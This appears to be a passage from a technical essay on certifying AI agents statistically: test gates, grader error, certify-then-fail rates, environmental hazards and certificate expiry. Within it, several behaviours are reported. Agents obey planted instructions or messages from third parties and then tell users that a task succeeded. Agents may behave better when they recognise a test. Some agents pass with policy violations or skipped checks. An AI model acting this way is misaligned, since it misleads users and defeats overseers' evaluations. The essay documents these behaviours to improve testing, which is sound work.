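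The safest approach is to run the whole system and count how often it succeeds. The ordinary gate then applies to the system as a single agent, and the correlation between its parts no longer matters. If that isn't possible, records of how the parts performed on the same tasks can narrow the limits on the system's success rate. In 717 missions with four agents on the same model, all four succeeded 53% of the time. Using only the success rates of single agents and pairs, Bhardwaj and colleagues could guarantee a rate of at least 24.6%. Adding the results for groups of three raised that minimum to 41.2%.

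They warn against filling the gap with a fitted model of the correlation. They simulated three parts whose individual and pairwise success rates matched a standard model exactly, but all three succeeded together less often than the model predicted. The model's lower bound, which should have been correct 95% of the time, was correct in 36% of tests with 250 missions and 1% of tests with 2,000, because more data moved the bound closer to the model's estimate, which was too high.

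## When the grader is wrong

Testing a whole system avoids the problem of combining certificates, but the tester still has to trust the grader. The error rates given so far assume that the grader marks every trial correctly. Real graders accept some failures and reject some successes, so a gate's result depends partly on the grader's errors.

### From the true success rate to the measured one

Let $s$ be the share of real successes that the grader accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts. An agent with a true success rate of $p$ then has a measured pass rate of

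$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose a grader accepts 97% of successes and 20% of failures. An agent with a true success rate of 0.70 then appears to have a rate of $0.97 \times 0.70 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.739$. The table shows how this affects the 9-of-10 gate when trials are independent.

| True success rate | Measured pass rate | Passes with a perfect grader | Passes with this grader |
|---|---|---|---|
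| 0.70 | 0.739 | 14.9% | 22.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.816 | 37.6% | 42.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.893 | 73.6% | 70.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.932 | 91.4% | 85.4% |

This grader overstates the success rate of agents whose true rate is below about 0.87 and understates it for agents above that, so false passes and false fails both become more common. For an agent with a true success rate of 0.95, the false-fail rate rises from 8.6% to 14.6%.

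A longer test reduces random variation in the measured success rate, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the expected measured rate of 0.739 and the true rate of 0.70. Suppose an issuer requires a success rate above 0.70 and sets the pass mark so that, with a perfect grader, an agent at exactly 0.70 would pass at most 5% of the time. With the imperfect grader, that agent passes about 21% of the time with 100 trials, 85% with 1,000, and practically always with 10,000.

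Exact confidence bounds account for chance variation in the trials, but not for the grader's mistakes. This limitation applies to the Clopper–Pearson bounds that Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) computed in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*. They used 1,000 trials of agents choosing tools, with a grader that combined fixed rules and a language model's verdict.

The size of the error depends on the kind of grader. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for computer-use agents, compared two graders with human verdicts on 120 completed tasks. A program that read the application's final state agreed with the humans on 113, and a language model agreed on 95. The model often had to infer the result from what the screen showed.

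All-pass gates suffer most from a grader that misses failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that monitored customer transactions and caught only about 20% of known fault patterns. If a grader caught 20% of failed trials and never rejected a success, 29 clean trials would rule out only failure rates above 49%, instead of 10%. (The paper's 20% refers to patterns of fault, not single trials, so this is only an illustration.)

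### Errors that repeat on every attempt

Many grader errors are built into the task and can fail an agent on every attempt. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes checkers that reject a valid result from tasks that are broken, for example by an outdated reference answer. Both faults are hard to spot. Two language models that independently reviewed 150 recorded runs disagreed about the verdict or the type of fault in 74 of them.

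Such faults bias the pass rate and also make trials of the same task correlated. Suppose the grader accepts anything on 20% of tasks, rejects everything on 3%, and marks the other 77% correctly. Overall, it accepts 97% of successes and 20% of failures. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task passes the 9-of-10 gate 22.0% of the time with ten different tasks, but 31.5% of the time with ten attempts at one task, because it is certain to pass if the grader accepts anything on that task. The grader alone produces a correlation of 0.16 between trials of the same task. The design effect would allow for the extra variance, but not for the rise in the expected pass rate from 0.70 to 0.739.

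Adding graders helps little if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge the logical relation between 1,000 pairs of sentences, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel should have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. Judging sentences is simpler than grading an agent's work, but a panel of similar models could easily make the same mistakes there too.

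### Correcting the measured rate

If the tester knows $s$ and $f$, solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. In the example, the correction turns 0.739 back into 0.70.

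The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by $s-f$. For the example grader, $s-f$ is 0.77, so the error grows by 30%. For a grader that accepts 60% of successes and 50% of failures, the error grows tenfold.

The error rates must also come from comparable trials. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) took error rates from a full set of cases and used them to correct scores on easier subsets. Of the 35 corrected scores, 30 came out above 100%.

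A grader's error rates can depend on which model it is grading, even on the same questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions. The difference $s-f$ was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so the grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In one comparison, using shared error rates for both models confidently ranked the worse one higher. A tester should therefore measure the grader's error rates on the agent being certified.

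Human labels need checking as well. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert reviewed 30 runs that human annotators had marked as successes and considered eight of them failures.

### A gate that allows for grader error

Testers have to estimate $s$ and $f$ from a limited number of human labels, so a gate should allow for that uncertainty too. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, published a method for this in January 2026. They work with failure rates. In terms of pass rates, with a required success rate of $p_0$, the steps are:

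1. Draw a random calibration sample of trials and have people label them. Run the grader on the same trials, and estimate $s$ from the $n_s$ real successes and $f$ from the $n_f$ real failures.
2. Convert the required success rate into the pass rate that this grader would report for it, $q_0 = s\,p_0 + f(1-p_0)$.
3. Run the grader on a much larger sample of $N$ trials.
4. Certify the agent if its measured pass rate is above

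$$q_0 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{N} + \frac{p_0^2\,s(1-s)}{n_s} + \frac{(1-p_0)^2 f(1-f)}{n_f}}.$$

The number 1.645 corresponds to a false-pass rate of 5%. The first term under the root accounts for chance variation in the large sample, and the other two account for uncertainty about $s$ and $f$.

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 0.95. People label 200 of its trials, about 190 successes and 10 failures, and the example grader then marks 2,000 more. For a requirement of 0.90, $q_0$ is 0.893 and the pass mark is 92.3%. The paper's formula gives this agent about a 68% chance of passing. If the tester knew the grader's error rates exactly, the agent would almost certainly pass. Feng, Shen and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap", and a larger calibration sample narrows it.

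In this example the grader makes the test worse. A gate that uses only the 200 human labels and requires 188 successes certifies the same agent 80% of the time, with a false-pass rate of 3.2% at a true success rate of 0.90. *Noisy but Valid* derives a condition for when a grader is worth using, and this grader doesn't meet it. A grader that accepted 99% of successes and 5% of failures would meet it easily and raise the agent's chance of passing to over 99%.

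The guarantee on false passes is also weaker than the paper's summary, which calls the 5% limit strict. The theorem adds remainder terms of unstated size to that limit, and they shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of each sample size. Ten labelled failures are few for such an approximation. A grader that catches 80% of failures has an 11% chance of catching all ten, and the formula then treats $f$ as zero with no uncertainty. The method also assumes independent trials. The experiments covered toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, not agents.

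A rival method, *prediction-powered inference*, starts from the success rate in the human labels and adjusts it based on the difference between the grader's pass rates on the large sample and the labelled one. In the experiments of Feng, Shen and colleagues, it usually certified good models more often than their own method did. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a formula for how many human labels the result is worth. In the example, the 200 labels and 2,000 graded trials together would be worth about 330 labels. That makes prediction-powered inference the better choice here, as long as the tester picks the trials for labelling at random.

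### High agreement is not enough

Many evaluators skip the correction if their grader agrees well with people. They usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For trials of an agent at 0.70, the example grader agrees with the truth 92% of the time and has a kappa of 0.80. But the same grader certified an agent that was below the requirement in 85% of tests with 1,000 trials.

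In September 2026, Arawjo released evalstats, a statistics package for AI evaluations, along with simulations of this problem. The simulations compared equally good groups and counted how often a standard test found a difference. The rate should have been 5%, but with pass/fail grades it could be about 37% even at a kappa of 0.81. With a five-point scale, the risk was greatest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, probably because a grader with little random noise agrees well with people, while any steady bias it has shows up clearly in the test.

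The same thing happened with real essays. Six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average grade had a kappa of 0.66 with human raters, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. The models' grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human grades for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). With prediction-powered inference and 30 human labels per topic, the false finding appeared in only 5% of repeated draws. These are errors in comparing groups, not false passes, but a gate that relies on uncorrected grades has the same weakness. Arawjo recommends correcting the grades no matter how good the agreement looks.

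### The right result by the wrong route

A grader can apply its criteria perfectly and still pass work that the issuer would reject. For example, if a bank's agent files a customer's dispute correctly but omits a legally required notice, a grader that checks only the final record will pass the work.

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often agents reach the right outcome without following the required process. The benchmark has 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. Seven models attempted each task once with a simulated customer, and the benchmark checked outcome and process separately. Of the 840 trials, 582 reached the right outcome, but 466 of those (80%) failed the process check, leaving 116 that passed both.

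Counting the process as well as the outcome therefore lowered the pass rate from 69% to 14%. The 95% margin of error on the 69% is about 3 percentage points if trials are independent, and about 8 even if all seven models always had the same result on a task. On the banking tasks, the pass rate was 94% on outcome alone, and an agent with that rate would pass the 9-of-10 gate 89% of the time. With the process included, the rate was 6%, and an agent with that rate would have practically no chance of passing the gate.

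Changing a few rules can matter almost as much. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself instead of leaving that to the software around it, and only one of its 120 trials passed both checks. When Yu and colleagues removed the rules about who submits and how, 22 of the same recorded trials passed.

The 80% figure is not a rate of lawbreaking, because some rules come from company procedures or the benchmark's own design, and software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how regulations were turned into checks. The figure also pools seven models with one trial per task, so it doesn't measure how consistently any one agent breaks the rules.

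It also depends heavily on another language model. Of the 466 trials, 329 failed only because the model acting as judge found a violation, while fixed rules caught the other 137. An expert who reviewed 120 trials from one agent agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failure verdicts and found ten failures the judge had missed. That is reassuring, but Yu and colleagues had used those trials to develop the judge. Other judges have done much worse at this kind of work. In *PROBE* (2026), a language model flagged policy violations in 77% of 207 cases, but human annotators found them in 20%.

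Other studies also find agents passing tasks in faulty ways, at rates that depend on the standard used. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to check successful τ-bench trials by three agents for faults such as policy violations and invented facts. Between 27% and 78% of the successes had at least one fault, depending on the agent and the type of task. When those trials were counted as failures, no agent had a pass^4 above 24%. *AgentLens* classifies 10.7% of coding agents' passing runs as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent reached a working fix through behaviour such as blind retries or skipped checks. The fix still passes its tests, so an issuer might reasonably accept it.

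Some violations hardly matter to a customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The most common violation, found in 128 of 140 runs by Claude, was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. An issuer who counted that as a failure would reject nearly all of those Claude runs. The issuer should therefore choose which violations cancel a pass as carefully as the pass mark, and fix both before testing begins.

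## How often certified agents fail afterwards

A buyer wants to know how likely a certified agent is to be inadequate. This differs from the tester's question of how often an inadequate agent would pass, because the answer depends not only on the test's error rates but also on which agents applied for the certificate and whether their work still resembles the test.

### What a pass means to a buyer

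Suppose 1,000 agents take the 9-of-10 gate with ten different tasks, and half have a true success rate of 0.70 while the other half have 0.95. About 75 of the 500 inadequate agents pass, as do about 457 of the 500 good ones. The *certify-then-fail rate*, the share of certified agents whose true success rate is below the requirement, is therefore roughly 14%.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of inadequate candidates, $F$ their chance of passing and $G$ the good candidates' chance of passing. Bayes' rule then gives the certify-then-fail rate as

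$$c = \frac{\pi F}{\pi F + (1-\pi)G}.$$

The probability that a certified agent is inadequate equals the probability that a candidate is inadequate and passes, divided by the probability that a candidate passes. The table uses the three layouts of the 9-of-10 gate, with a correlation of 0.5 and the beta curve.

| | Ten tasks, once each | Five tasks, twice each | One task, ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
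| An inadequate agent passes (false-pass rate) | 14.9% | 20.6% | 50.0% |
| A candidate is inadequate and passes | 7.5% | 10.3% | 25.0% |
| A certified agent is inadequate (certify-then-fail rate) | 14.0% | 19.4% | 35.6% |
| A certified agent fails its next new task | 8.5% | 9.8% | 13.9% |

The last row is $0.30c + 0.05(1-c)$, because inadequate agents fail 30% of new tasks and good ones fail 5%. An untested candidate fails 17.5% of new tasks on average. The gate roughly halves that rate if it uses ten different tasks, but reduces it by only about a fifth if it repeats one task.

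These quantities are easy to confuse because several are called "consumer's risk". OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal metrology, defines the term in words as the probability that "a non-conforming item will be accepted", which sounds like the false-pass rate, but its formula gives the joint probability in the second row. In its example, a factory makes 100 resistors, ten of them out of tolerance, and an inspection accepts 84, one of them bad. The joint probability is 1% (1 of 100), the certify-then-fail rate is 1.2% (1 of 84) and the false-pass rate is 10% (1 of 10). The first two are close only because most resistors pass. A test that certifies very few agents has a low joint probability even if most of those certificates are undeserved.

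Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) compare the two traditions in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*. They consider false-pass and false-fail rates useful for designing a test but "operationally useless" once the result is in, because those rates depend on the true defect rate, which nobody knows. The inspector then needs the probability that the product is bad given the number of defects in the sample.

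In the ten-task layout, an agent with nine passes has a 27.8% chance of being inadequate, compared with 4.5% for an agent with ten. Both receive the same certificate, and the 14.0% chance for certified agents overall is an average over the two groups.

### How much depends on the candidates

The same gate can produce mostly deserved certificates for one group of applicants and mostly undeserved ones for another. In the next table, only the share of candidates at 0.70 varies, and the 40-of-44 gate with 44 different tasks is added.

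| Share of candidates at 0.70 | Ten tasks, once each | Five tasks, twice each | One task, ten times | 40 of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 12.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 14.0% | 19.4% | 35.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 39.5% | 49.1% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 59.5% | 68.4% | 83.3% | 0.9% |

Even the one-task gate gives few bad certificates if developers test carefully in private and submit only agents they trust. But when nine in ten candidates are inadequate, most certificates from any of the ten-trial layouts go to inadequate agents. A 5% limit on false passes still allows many bad certificates. The 17-of-19 gate meets that limit for agents with a true success rate of 0.70, but its certify-then-fail rate is 30.8% when 90% of candidates are inadequate.

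Real candidates probably include many near misses, whereas the last column looks reassuring because 0.70 is so far below 0.95. If every success rate from 0 to 1 were equally common, 50.6% of the agents that pass the 9-of-10 gate on ten different tasks would be below the required 0.90, as would 21.5% of those that pass the 40-of-44 gate. Many would fall only slightly short. Agents certified by the ten-trial gate would fail 12.5% of new tasks on average, compared with the 10% the requirement allows.

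An issuer can also set a limit on the certify-then-fail rate itself. Reliability engineers call this rate the posterior consumer's risk, and *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) sets a maximum for it before choosing the size of the test. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses similar criteria for tests that count a vehicle's failures over a set duration. Both methods start from a distribution of candidates. Göb and colleagues advise estimating it from past inspections, or from structured interviews with experts if there are no good records. A new certificate for agents has no past inspections, so its first estimates of the certify-then-fail rate will be partly guesswork.

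### Checking certificates with a retest

The issuer can replace the guess with a measurement by retesting a random sample of certified agents on fresh tasks. Suppose 200 of them take the 9-of-10 gate again with ten new tasks each, and 161 pass. It would be wrong to conclude that the 39 that failed were all inadequate, because good agents fail this gate 8.6% of the time. If $r$ is the share that passes the retest, then $r = cF + (1-c)G$, so

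$$c = \frac{G-r}{G-F} = \frac{0.914-0.805}{0.914-0.149} = 14.2\%.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, where an inadequate agent corresponds to a patient with the disease and a failed retest to a positive test result. With 200 agents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 21%.

A retest must use new tasks. In the one-task layout, an inadequate agent that has passed once passes again on the same task 88% of the time, and a good agent does so 98% of the time, so a retest on that task can hardly distinguish the two. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula is undefined when a test gives positive results equally often for both groups, because the denominator is then zero.

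The estimate also assumes that every agent is at either 0.70 or 0.95. The issuer can avoid that assumption by reporting the share of fresh tasks that certified agents fail. That share directly estimates the last row of the first table, which is what most customers care about. If the issuer draws the fresh tasks from recent customer requests, the retest also detects changes since certification.

### The same tasks in a messier environment

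Everything so far assumes that the tasks an agent gets after certification come from the same population as the test tasks, but the mix of requests can change. Suppose an agent handles 98% of simple bookings and 68% of complicated ones. If 10% of requests are complicated, its success rate is 0.95. If 40% are complicated, the rate falls to 0.86, below the requirement.

The surroundings of a task can matter even more than the mix. In September 2026, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps, and ran each one in several versions. The instruction and the correct result stayed the same. One version was plain, and others contained up to four hazards:

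- a message from someone other than the user, asking for a change to the task,
- an instruction planted in a record the agent has to read,
- a request to change something in an app the task doesn't involve,
- an error message that doesn't reveal whether the agent's last action went through.

Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% in the plain version to 31.3% with all the hazards combined. The table lists the pass rates of three of the strongest models and the chance that an agent with each rate would pass the 9-of-10 gate if the tasks were independent.

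| Model | Plain | With hazards | Passes gate, plain | Passes gate, with hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 56.0% | 95.7% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 72.5% | 76.7% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 27.5% | 82.7% | under 0.1% |

The models' ranking also changed. Astra came fifth in the plain version and first with hazards, so a buyer who chose by the plain scores would have picked a weaker model for a messy environment.

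On average, the message from another person caused the most failures. By itself, it eliminated 42.2% of the passes the models had achieved in the plain version, compared with 21.8% for the ambiguous error, 19.3% for the request about another app and 9.7% for the planted instruction. In Lia and Roy Dipta's example, a user asks for a particular new password while a contact emails to suggest a different one. In about half of the runs in which the agent read such a message, it obeyed the message and then told the user that the task had succeeded. A company that counts only complaints or reported errors could therefore miss many of these failures for some time.

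In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into tool calls and found that most models coped well. This seems to conflict with the finding about errors, but the errors were of different kinds. An agent can safely retry after a plain timeout, but if a payment may already have gone through, it has to check before paying again. Rabanser and colleagues found models more sensitive to rewording of the instructions than to the faults, and any group of real customers would word their requests differently.

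The 31.3% does not predict how agents perform in ordinary use, because Lia and Roy Dipta designed the hazards themselves and planted every one that fitted the task. In most scenarios they also told the agent to read the user's messages, which exposed it to the hazards. Small design choices had large effects. The planted instruction turned 3.6% of passes into failures when it appeared in an email, but 24.3% when it appeared in a text message.

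The drop in an agent's real success rate would depend on how common such situations are. If Claude Fable 5.1 met the full set of hazards on a share $h$ of requests and none on the rest, its success rate would be $0.966 - 0.406h$, which is below 0.90 once $h$ exceeds about 16%. An issuer can estimate $h$ from records of real requests, but not from a test in a plain environment.

### A score meant to predict later failures

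Some developers try to predict failures by combining test results with other evidence about an agent. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (July 2026), Bousetouane proposes a readiness score based on the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, evidence that it complies with regulations, and the organisation's arrangements for supervising it. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which makes the software that calculates the score.

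The test covered 12 configurations of three models in healthcare and finance, each with either weak or thorough instructions, tools and safeguards. Each configuration received a score from 25 turns of conversation containing traps, then took a pass/fail exam of ten turns with different traps. Eight failed and four passed. The score correctly ranked 31 of the 32 pairs of one failing and one passing configuration, and the other pair tied. This gives an AUC of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is the average for random scores.

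This is weak evidence about how often certified agents fail in use, because the "later" failures come from another short exam in the same software. The sample is also small, with only twelve configurations. Every combination of model and set-up had the same outcomes in healthcare and finance, so the number of independent results may be closer to six.

The results also don't show that the extra parts of the score help. The paper reports an AUC of 0.80 for the behaviour score alone, but its table of results contradicts this. Every configuration that failed the exam had a behaviour score of about 52 or less, and every one that passed had at least 96. On those figures, the behaviour score alone orders all 32 pairs correctly, slightly better than the full score.

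A larger experiment in the same paper is more useful for deciding when a certificate should lapse. Over 10,000 turns with traps, the medium-sized model made errors on 49.8% of turns with the weak set-up and 0.5% with the thorough one. The set-ups were chosen to differ widely, and the traps make errors much more common than in normal use. Still, changing an agent's instructions and tools can matter as much as changing its model.

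### Leaked tasks and recognised tests

Suppose three of the ten test tasks have leaked to the developer and the agent is certain to pass them. If its success rate on other tasks is 0.70, it passes the 9-of-10 gate 32.9% of the time instead of 14.9%. If five have leaked, it passes 52.8% of the time. An agent with web access may also find the answers to a published benchmark during the test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new variants of tasks, partly to prevent this.

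An agent could also behave differently because it recognises the test, for instance from invented customer names or an account with no history. If it succeeds 95% of the time when it recognises a test and 70% of the time otherwise, 10,000 recognisable trials will estimate the 95% precisely but won't measure the 70%. To estimate the 70%, the issuer has to grade real requests, choosing them at random after the agent has finished them so that it can't tell which ones will be graded.

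### When a finite test can certify a broader claim

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026, ICML) examines how far any test can support claims about tasks outside it. The answer depends on whether the claim is about average performance across tasks or about performance on every task.

A claim about averages can cover several mixes of tasks, such as the booking mixes with 10% and 40% complicated requests. If $m$ mixes share no tasks, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to $m$, because results from one mix give no information about another. If the mixes overlap, the tester can use one test for all of them by drawing tasks from a single blend and weighting each result by how common that kind of task is in the mix of interest relative to the blend.

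The booking agent could be tested on an equal blend of simple and complicated requests. The tester would weight simple requests by 1.8 and complicated ones by 0.2 to estimate the success rate for the mix with 10% complicated requests. For the 40% mix, the weights would be 1.2 and 0.8. The same test results would then give estimates that average 0.95 and 0.86, the agent's true success rates on the two mixes.

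Wu and colleagues prove that the number of trials needed to estimate all $m$ averages to within $\varepsilon$, with a total risk of error $\delta$, is at most of the order

$$\frac{(1+V)\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $V$ measures how far the most unusual mix is from the best available blend. It is at most 0.64 for the two booking mixes, so covering both requires little extra testing. The method doesn't help with a kind of request that is missing from the blend, because there are no results to reweight.

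For claims about every task, the result is negative. Wu and colleagues consider programs that take a string of $n$ bits as input, and a tester who can run them but not look inside. Such a program can contain a small block of failing inputs anywhere. They prove that no tester can reliably estimate the number of failing inputs to within $M$ if the number of trials $T$ satisfies

$$T(2M+1) \le 2^{n-2}.$$

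With 40-bit inputs and $M = 1{,}000$, the bound is about 137 million trials. A tester who ran that many could still easily miss a block of 2,001 failing inputs. The proof works even with a simple program, because two simple comparisons are enough to define the block.

This is consistent with random sampling working well for averages. The 2,001 failures make up about two in a billion inputs, so a customer making a random request would almost never trigger one. They matter if someone searches for them, or if the mix of requests changes in a way that makes them common.

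The limit can disappear if there is a known link between tested and untested tasks. Wu and colleagues give the example of programs that check whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. A program that uses the wrong set fails on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random trials will almost certainly expose it. Nobody has established a comparable rule for agents, whose failures may cluster in a few kinds of request. A certificate covering every possible booking would therefore need evidence from outside the test, such as software that makes certain errors impossible. Wu and colleagues recommend that any guarantee state its assumptions about the tasks it covers.

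### What a certificate should state

A buyer can use a certificate properly only if it describes the claim, the test and the agent in enough detail to show when they no longer apply. OIML already expects inspectors to document their decision rule, including how it allows for uncertainty. Bousetouane's software ties each score to a version of the agent and to its instructions, reference material and test records. A certificate for the booking agent could look like this:

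| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Average success over flight-booking requests; required rate 0.90 |
| Agent | Exact version of the model, instructions, tools and surrounding software |
| Tasks | 44 requests drawn at random from last month's customers; 10% complicated |
| Trials | One per request, with the environment reset each time |
| Gate and error rates | 40 of 44; passes 4.4% of agents at 0.80, 54.7% at 0.90 and 93.3% at 0.95 |
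| Result | 42 of 44; true success rate at least 0.86 with 95% confidence |
| Attempts | First attempt; no other versions submitted |
| Grader | Program that checks the final booking; error rates measured on this agent |
| Not covered | Conflicting messages from third parties; guarantees for any single kind of request |
| Valid until | Two months from the test, or any change to the agent |

The result in the example supports a success rate of 0.86, below the required 0.90. The issuer may reasonably certify the agent anyway, but a buyer who needs firm evidence of 0.90 should ask for a larger test. A certify-then-fail rate describes a group of certified agents, not this one, so the issuer should publish it separately from the table, with the retest results used to calculate it.

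### When it should lapse

Any change to the model, instructions, tools or surrounding software should suspend the certificate until the agent passes a new test on fresh tasks. The model's provider may change it without telling the developer, so the developer needs either a fixed version or a promise of notice. The certificate should also lapse if the mix of requests moves outside the stated range. A leak of test tasks undermines the certificate only if it happened before the test. After a later leak, the issuer only has to replace the leaked tasks before the next test.

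A fixed expiry date is still necessary because nobody notices every change. Rabanser and colleagues mention migrated databases, altered data formats and updated tools. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same research, recommends regular retesting to detect "silent degradation".

The interval should depend on how often agents deteriorate. Suppose that each month a certified good agent has a probability $d$ of falling below the requirement without anyone noticing. If the certify-then-fail rate starts at $c_0$ and no inadequate agent improves, after $t$ months it is

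$$c_t = 1-(1-c_0)(1-d)^t.$$

With $d = 5\%$, a figure chosen only for illustration, even a gate that starts with 0.1% of its certified agents inadequate has 14% inadequate after three months and 46% after a year. To keep this share below 10%, certificates would have to expire after two months. A longer initial test would hardly help, because nearly all the inadequate agents were adequate when they passed. The issuer can estimate $d$ by retesting agents certified at different times.

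Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An agent whose success rate stays at 0.95 fails a 40-of-44 check 6.7% of the time, so with quarterly checks it has a 24% chance of failing at least one in a year. If an agent fails a check because of ordinary mistakes, the issuer should run a larger test before withdrawing the certificate. If the agent can make payments or delete records, the issuer should suspend it before running the larger test.
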